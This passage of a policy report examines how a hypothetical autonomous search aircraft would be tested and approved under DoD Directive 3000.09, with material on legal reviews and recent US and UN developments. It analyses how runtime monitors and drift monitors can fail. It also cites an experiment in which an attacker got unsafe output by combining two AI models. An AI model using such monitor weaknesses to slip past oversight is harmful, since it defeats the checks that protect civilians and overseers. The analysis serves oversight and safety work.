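| Conditions | Daylight, no fog, wind of up to 5 metres a second |
| Weapons | One missile per mission |

The duration limit reduces the number of civilian vehicles the aircraft meets. Suppose 50 an hour use a track through the box, and the aircraft mistakes one in 1,000 for a tank. If each mission lasted an hour, the aircraft would average one wrongful attack every 20 missions. If commanders launched it for only ten minutes, after a scout had reported tanks, it would average one every 120 missions.

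The wind limit is needed because the proof that the aircraft cannot enter a village assumed still air. The proof left a margin of 56 metres, and a tailwind of 5 metres a second would use up about 40 metres of that. Carrying only one missile does not prevent a mistake, but it stops an aircraft from repeating it on the same mission.

These restrictions can make the weapon much less useful. Suppose half of the missions commanders want are in daylight, 80 percent are free of fog and 70 percent are away from towns. If these conditions are independent, the weapon may be used on only 28 percent of them. An enemy who learns the limits can also avoid the weapon by moving at night.

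Driverless-car companies do the same when they declare the roads, weather and speeds a car is designed for. Richard and colleagues caution that military conditions are harder to declare in advance, because an enemy contests them. Someone also has to notice when the aircraft leaves its envelope. It is easy to tell when the hour is up, but harder to tell that fog has formed over the target when the air at the base is clear.

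### A runtime monitor and its weak points

A runtime monitor is a simpler component that checks the system during use and blocks or replaces actions outside set limits. On the search aircraft, it would sit between the planner and the release mechanism, and permit a release only if all of these checks pass:

- The aim point is inside the search area by more than the largest possible position error.
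- The mission's time limit has not passed.
- No abort order has arrived.
- Two separate position sources agree to within 30 metres.
- The classifier's score comes from a picture less than half a second old.
- The person detector finds nobody within 150 metres of the aim point.

A missing or late reading counts as a failed check. Engineers only have to prove that no release command can bypass the monitor and that the monitor applies its rules correctly, so the planner itself can be too complicated to verify. Richard and colleagues describe similar designs for AI agents, in which engineers verify a policy before deployment and software checks each proposed action against it. They recommend this approach for the limits of the envelope, because a mission goal in ordinary language is too vague for a proof.

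A monitor gives much less protection if it relies on the same sensors as the planner, or on separate sensors that fail in the same conditions, such as a second camera in haze. Suppose the planner would order a wrongful attack on one mission in 100, and the monitor independently catches 95 percent of these. The rate falls to one in 2,000. If a fifth of the planner's errors instead come from a sensor fault that also affects the monitor, the monitor misses all of those and still catches 95 percent of the rest, so the rate is about one in 420.

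The monitor will also block some legitimate attacks. If each of the six checks independently rejects 2 percent of legitimate attacks, the monitor blocks 11 percent of them. Crews who lose too many targets this way may ask for looser limits.

Blocking an action also leaves open what the aircraft should do instead. A driverless car can usually slow down and stop at the roadside, but a weapon in flight has no equivalent option.

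| Situation | Possible fallback | How it could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Searching | Fly home | A false navigation signal leads the aircraft over a town |
| On an attack run | Break off and circle | The tank fires on friendly troops |
| Missile in flight | Guide it to empty ground | There is none within reach |
| Low fuel and no radio link | Land at once | The enemy captures the aircraft and its missile |

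Designers have to choose a fallback for each situation, and testers have to test it like any other behaviour. Switching to the fallback can also cause problems. If the planner repeats a request every second and the monitor blocks it each time, the aircraft could circle the same tank until it runs out of fuel.

### The Pentagon's two senior reviews

Directive 3000.09 sets out two senior reviews, one before formal development and one before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon in both. The under secretary for research and engineering must also approve it in the first review, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment in the second.

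| Subject | What officials verify before development | What they verify before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | The design allows commanders and operators to exercise it | Demonstrations have shown that they can |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy action | Tests have assessed performance under those conditions |
| Failures | The design minimises their probability and consequences | Safeguards are in place, with monitoring for changes in surroundings, data and use |
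| Correction | No separate requirement | Engineers can reprogram the system fast enough to correct unintended behaviour |
| Law | A preliminary legal review is complete | A legal review is complete |

Semi-autonomous weapons need neither review, nor do supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles by attacking objects instead of people. A ship's gun that shoots down missiles is therefore exempt. The search aircraft needs both reviews because it also has an autonomous mode, even if crews nearly always send it against a column that a scout has reported.

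The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews in cases of urgent military need. The waiver clause does not mention the directive's separate section on testing, so testing would still be required, but the evidence would go through one less check.

That section requires "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior" but gives no method. Testers can look for results they didn't predict, even though they can't write a test for a behaviour nobody has thought of. They could record the trajectory they expect before each of 1,000 simulated missions and have software compare it with the actual one. If 990 runs match, experts can study the other ten.

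The Department of Defense also requires testing each time a weapon is changed after its first operational trials. The tests must show that critical safety features have not degraded and identify any new operating states, using automated tools wherever feasible. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation can then order tailored tests of each new or revised state. If the state transition matrix has changed, the whole system may need another operational test.

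Suppose an update gives the search aircraft a sixth mode, in which it waits over a suspected hiding place. With the radio link up or down and three fuel bands, the number of states rises from 30 to 36, and the matrix grows from 900 cells to 1,296. Testers then have six new states to examine and 396 new cells to mark as permitted or forbidden. If the designers permit a step straight from waiting to attack, the aircraft could skip the wide-angle search for people that it makes in search mode, and testing the waiting mode alone would not reveal this.

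Retraining a classifier adds no states and changes no cells, but it could alter the aircraft's choice of targets more than the new mode does. The general rule on changes covers retraining but requires only "appropriate" testing. A new senior review is necessary only if the algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ so substantially that the weapon falls outside its earlier approval. A series of weekly updates could take the weapon outside that approval even if no single update is substantial. Officials should therefore compare each version with the one they approved, not just with last week's.

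### Legal reviews, and British and NATO practice

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to determine whether a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol but carries out legal reviews under its own policy. Directive 3000.09 requires such a review when a service buys or modifies an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon.

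A lawyer reviewing a rifle can assume that a soldier will choose the target. For the search aircraft, the lawyer needs the testers' error rates to judge whether commanders can direct the weapon at military objectives. Those rates depend on the traffic and the weather, so the legal conclusion holds only within the operating envelope. Changing the region or classifier can undermine it even if the missile stays the same.

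Britain is a party to the protocol, and military lawyers at the Ministry of Defence's doctrine centre carry out its reviews. The ministry issued rules for dependable AI in November 2024, which apply alongside its requirements for safety cases. NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021, including lawfulness and reliability, but leaves its members to approve weapons.

Allies can therefore approve the same aircraft with different limits. Richard and colleagues imagine a national system joining a coalition network and bringing its own rules of engagement and chain of authorisation. As soon as it joins, the certified list of connections and the division of responsibility between the countries are out of date.

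### When evidence expires

Test evidence describes one version of a system in one set of conditions. Different changes invalidate different parts of it.

| Change | Evidence that no longer holds | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| New map | Checks that the aircraft stays in its area | The boundaries and forbidden zones |
| Retrained classifier | Target recognition and the overall failure rate | Perception, then complete missions |
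| Stored memory from earlier flights | Trials that began with an empty memory | Missions with realistic stored memory |
| Move from desert to farmland | Nearly everything about perception and civilian traffic | Most of the programme |
| New enemy decoy | Results against the old decoys | Attacks involving the new one |

The last two changes happen without an engineer making them, so a rule to test only after a software release would miss them. The directive also requires monitoring for changes in the operational environment, which should detect them if someone carries it out.

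Richard and colleagues describe one way to detect changes inside the system. Testers keep a frozen copy of the approved version, replay a sample of live inputs through it, and compare its output with that of the fielded version. If the outputs differ on two of 1,000 pictures in the first week and on 45 after three months, the fielded aircraft has changed and its approval needs to be reviewed. But if the enemy paints its tanks a new colour, both versions may miss them and their outputs will still match. So the testers also need to check the aircraft's output against the truth, for instance by having analysts label a random sample of its pictures.

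A monitor that keeps updating its baseline for normal behaviour can miss a slow decline in performance. If the error rate rises by 0.1 percentage points a week, no week looks much worse than the one before, but after a year the rate is 5.2 points higher. Richard and colleagues recommend pairing such monitors with a fixed reference.

Adding partners can also invalidate earlier test evidence. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker obtained unsafe output 43 percent of the time by combining two AI models, compared with less than 3 percent when attacking either model alone. The experiment concerned deliberate misuse of AI models, not aircraft, but it is a reason to test a new team together, even if each member has already been tested separately.

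The directive's demands conflict here, because engineers must be able to correct the software quickly, but every correction makes some evidence obsolete. Repairing a classifier might take a day, but repeating 299 live missions at two a day would take another five months. One answer, which Richard and colleagues take from the regulation of medical devices, is to authorise a limited range of changes in advance. Officials could allow new maps into service once they pass automated tests, but require live flights after any change to the classifier.

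The approval can be set to lapse, for example, after six months, after 500 missions, or when intelligence officers report a new decoy, whichever comes first. It should name the official who must then ground the aircraft or renew the case.

### The directive's rewrite, test offices and Congress

President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 on 5 June 2026. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, it instructs national security agencies to adopt AI faster and revokes some of the Biden administration's restrictions. *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (Freedberg, 2026) calls the planned revision of military AI safeguards sweeping.

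The memorandum directs the Pentagon to rewrite Directive 3000.09, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The department had 90 days, so the new text was due in early September, but no public report of one had appeared by early December. An unpublished replacement may exist, but outsiders can examine only the 2023 version and cannot yet tell whether the senior reviews, the waiver or the retest rules will change.

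Human Rights Watch (2023) called the existing text an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the text has no specific testing protocols for AI, and reports that congressional Democrats fear the rewrite will weaken safety procedures and human input.

Someone will have to enforce the new text, and the current retest rules rely on the operational test office to decide which changes need more testing. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that office's staff cut from 94 to 46 and its contractor support ended, arguing that the office duplicated work done elsewhere. The armed services run the tests themselves, so test flights can continue, but the office has fewer people to question a test plan or notice that an update has changed the state transition matrix.

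Oversight of AI is thinly staffed as well. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, reported in *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026) that the Pentagon knew of 378 uses of AI across the department and that a January 2026 strategy gives priority to speed. The office that oversees responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts by February, according to Oliverio's *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026).

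GAO asked ten parts of the Pentagon about one AI project each. Four said that none of their project's requirements matched the department's principles for responsible AI, and three were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's output, as EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports. The projects included target-recognition weapons, according to *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026). We can't estimate a rate for all 378 projects from ten selected ones. Still, the uncertainty about monitoring is worrying, because the plan to detect expired evidence depends on monitoring.

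Congress could make some of the rules harder to change by putting them in a statute, which the department could not rewrite as it can its own directive. The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a Senate bill, would write policy and oversight for autonomous weapons into federal law. The bill also declares a policy of using autonomy and AI as much as practicable, so it does not aim to stop such weapons. A Senate panel has separately approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons. Existing defence legislation addresses the waiver policy for autonomous weapons, according to commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, and requires a new steering committee on advanced AI to report to Congress by 31 January 2027.

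### The Geneva decision

Governments meeting at the United Nations in Geneva agreed in November 2026 to start drafting international rules on autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to produce a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be binding, according to *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, 2026). The United States had wanted a slower route to a voluntary agreement, and Russia has resisted binding rules.

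The decision doesn't yet change what testers have to do. It could if the drafters adopt the limits that the ICRC has urged since 2021 on the targets, duration, area and scale of an autonomous weapon's use. Testers would then have to show that a weapon stays within internationally agreed limits as well as those its government has chosen. They could easily check a limit of one hour, but a rule requiring "meaningful" human control would first have to be put into testable terms, as "excessive" and "near" do.

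### Whether to field faster

The Pentagon's case for speed rests largely on drones, which are cheap and change quickly. A spokesperson for its counter-drone task force said that it "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). A later memo is meant to reform the long approval process for such weapons (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). The department is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command, and *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes its first deadlines.

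Delay can kill soldiers who have no defence against drones while officials review one. Fielding a weapon also produces evidence about a real enemy that no test range can supply. Faster fielding need not mean less testing. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) found that leading companies get complex products to market quickly by testing repeatedly during development, and made 13 recommendations to bring the Pentagon's policies closer to this practice.

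The argument against fielding is that it exposes civilians and friendly troops to faults that testing might have caught, and that shared software can repeat a fault across a whole fleet before anyone understands it. The AI company Anthropic argued something similar when it refused to let the Pentagon use its models in fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that frontier AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" for this, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*. His statement carries some weight because the company was arguing against a use of its own product. But it concerned large general-purpose models, which the Pentagon is not publicly known to use inside an autonomous weapon, and the search aircraft's classifier is much narrower than those models.

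The disagreement depends partly on numbers that nobody has. Suppose the search aircraft would save four soldiers a month, so that six more months of testing would mean 24 more soldiers' deaths. Suppose a hidden flaw would kill 60 civilians before anyone grounded the fleet, and the extra tests would have a 70 percent chance of finding it. On a simple count of lives, the delay is worthwhile only if the chance of such a flaw is above 57 percent, or above 14 percent if the aircraft would save only one soldier a month. The law of war does not permit so simple a count, because attackers must take feasible precautions to spare civilians whatever the benefit to their own side.

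The argument for fielding quickly is strongest for a supervised gun that shoots down drones over a base, and Directive 3000.09 already exempts many such weapons from senior review. The argument is much weaker for an aircraft that searches for vehicles among civilian traffic. Officials could first fly that aircraft unarmed over the war zone. The software would log each attack it would have made, and analysts would check the targets. This would test the classifier against real traffic and camouflage without risking a wrongful strike, although the enemy might save its best decoys until the aircraft carried missiles.
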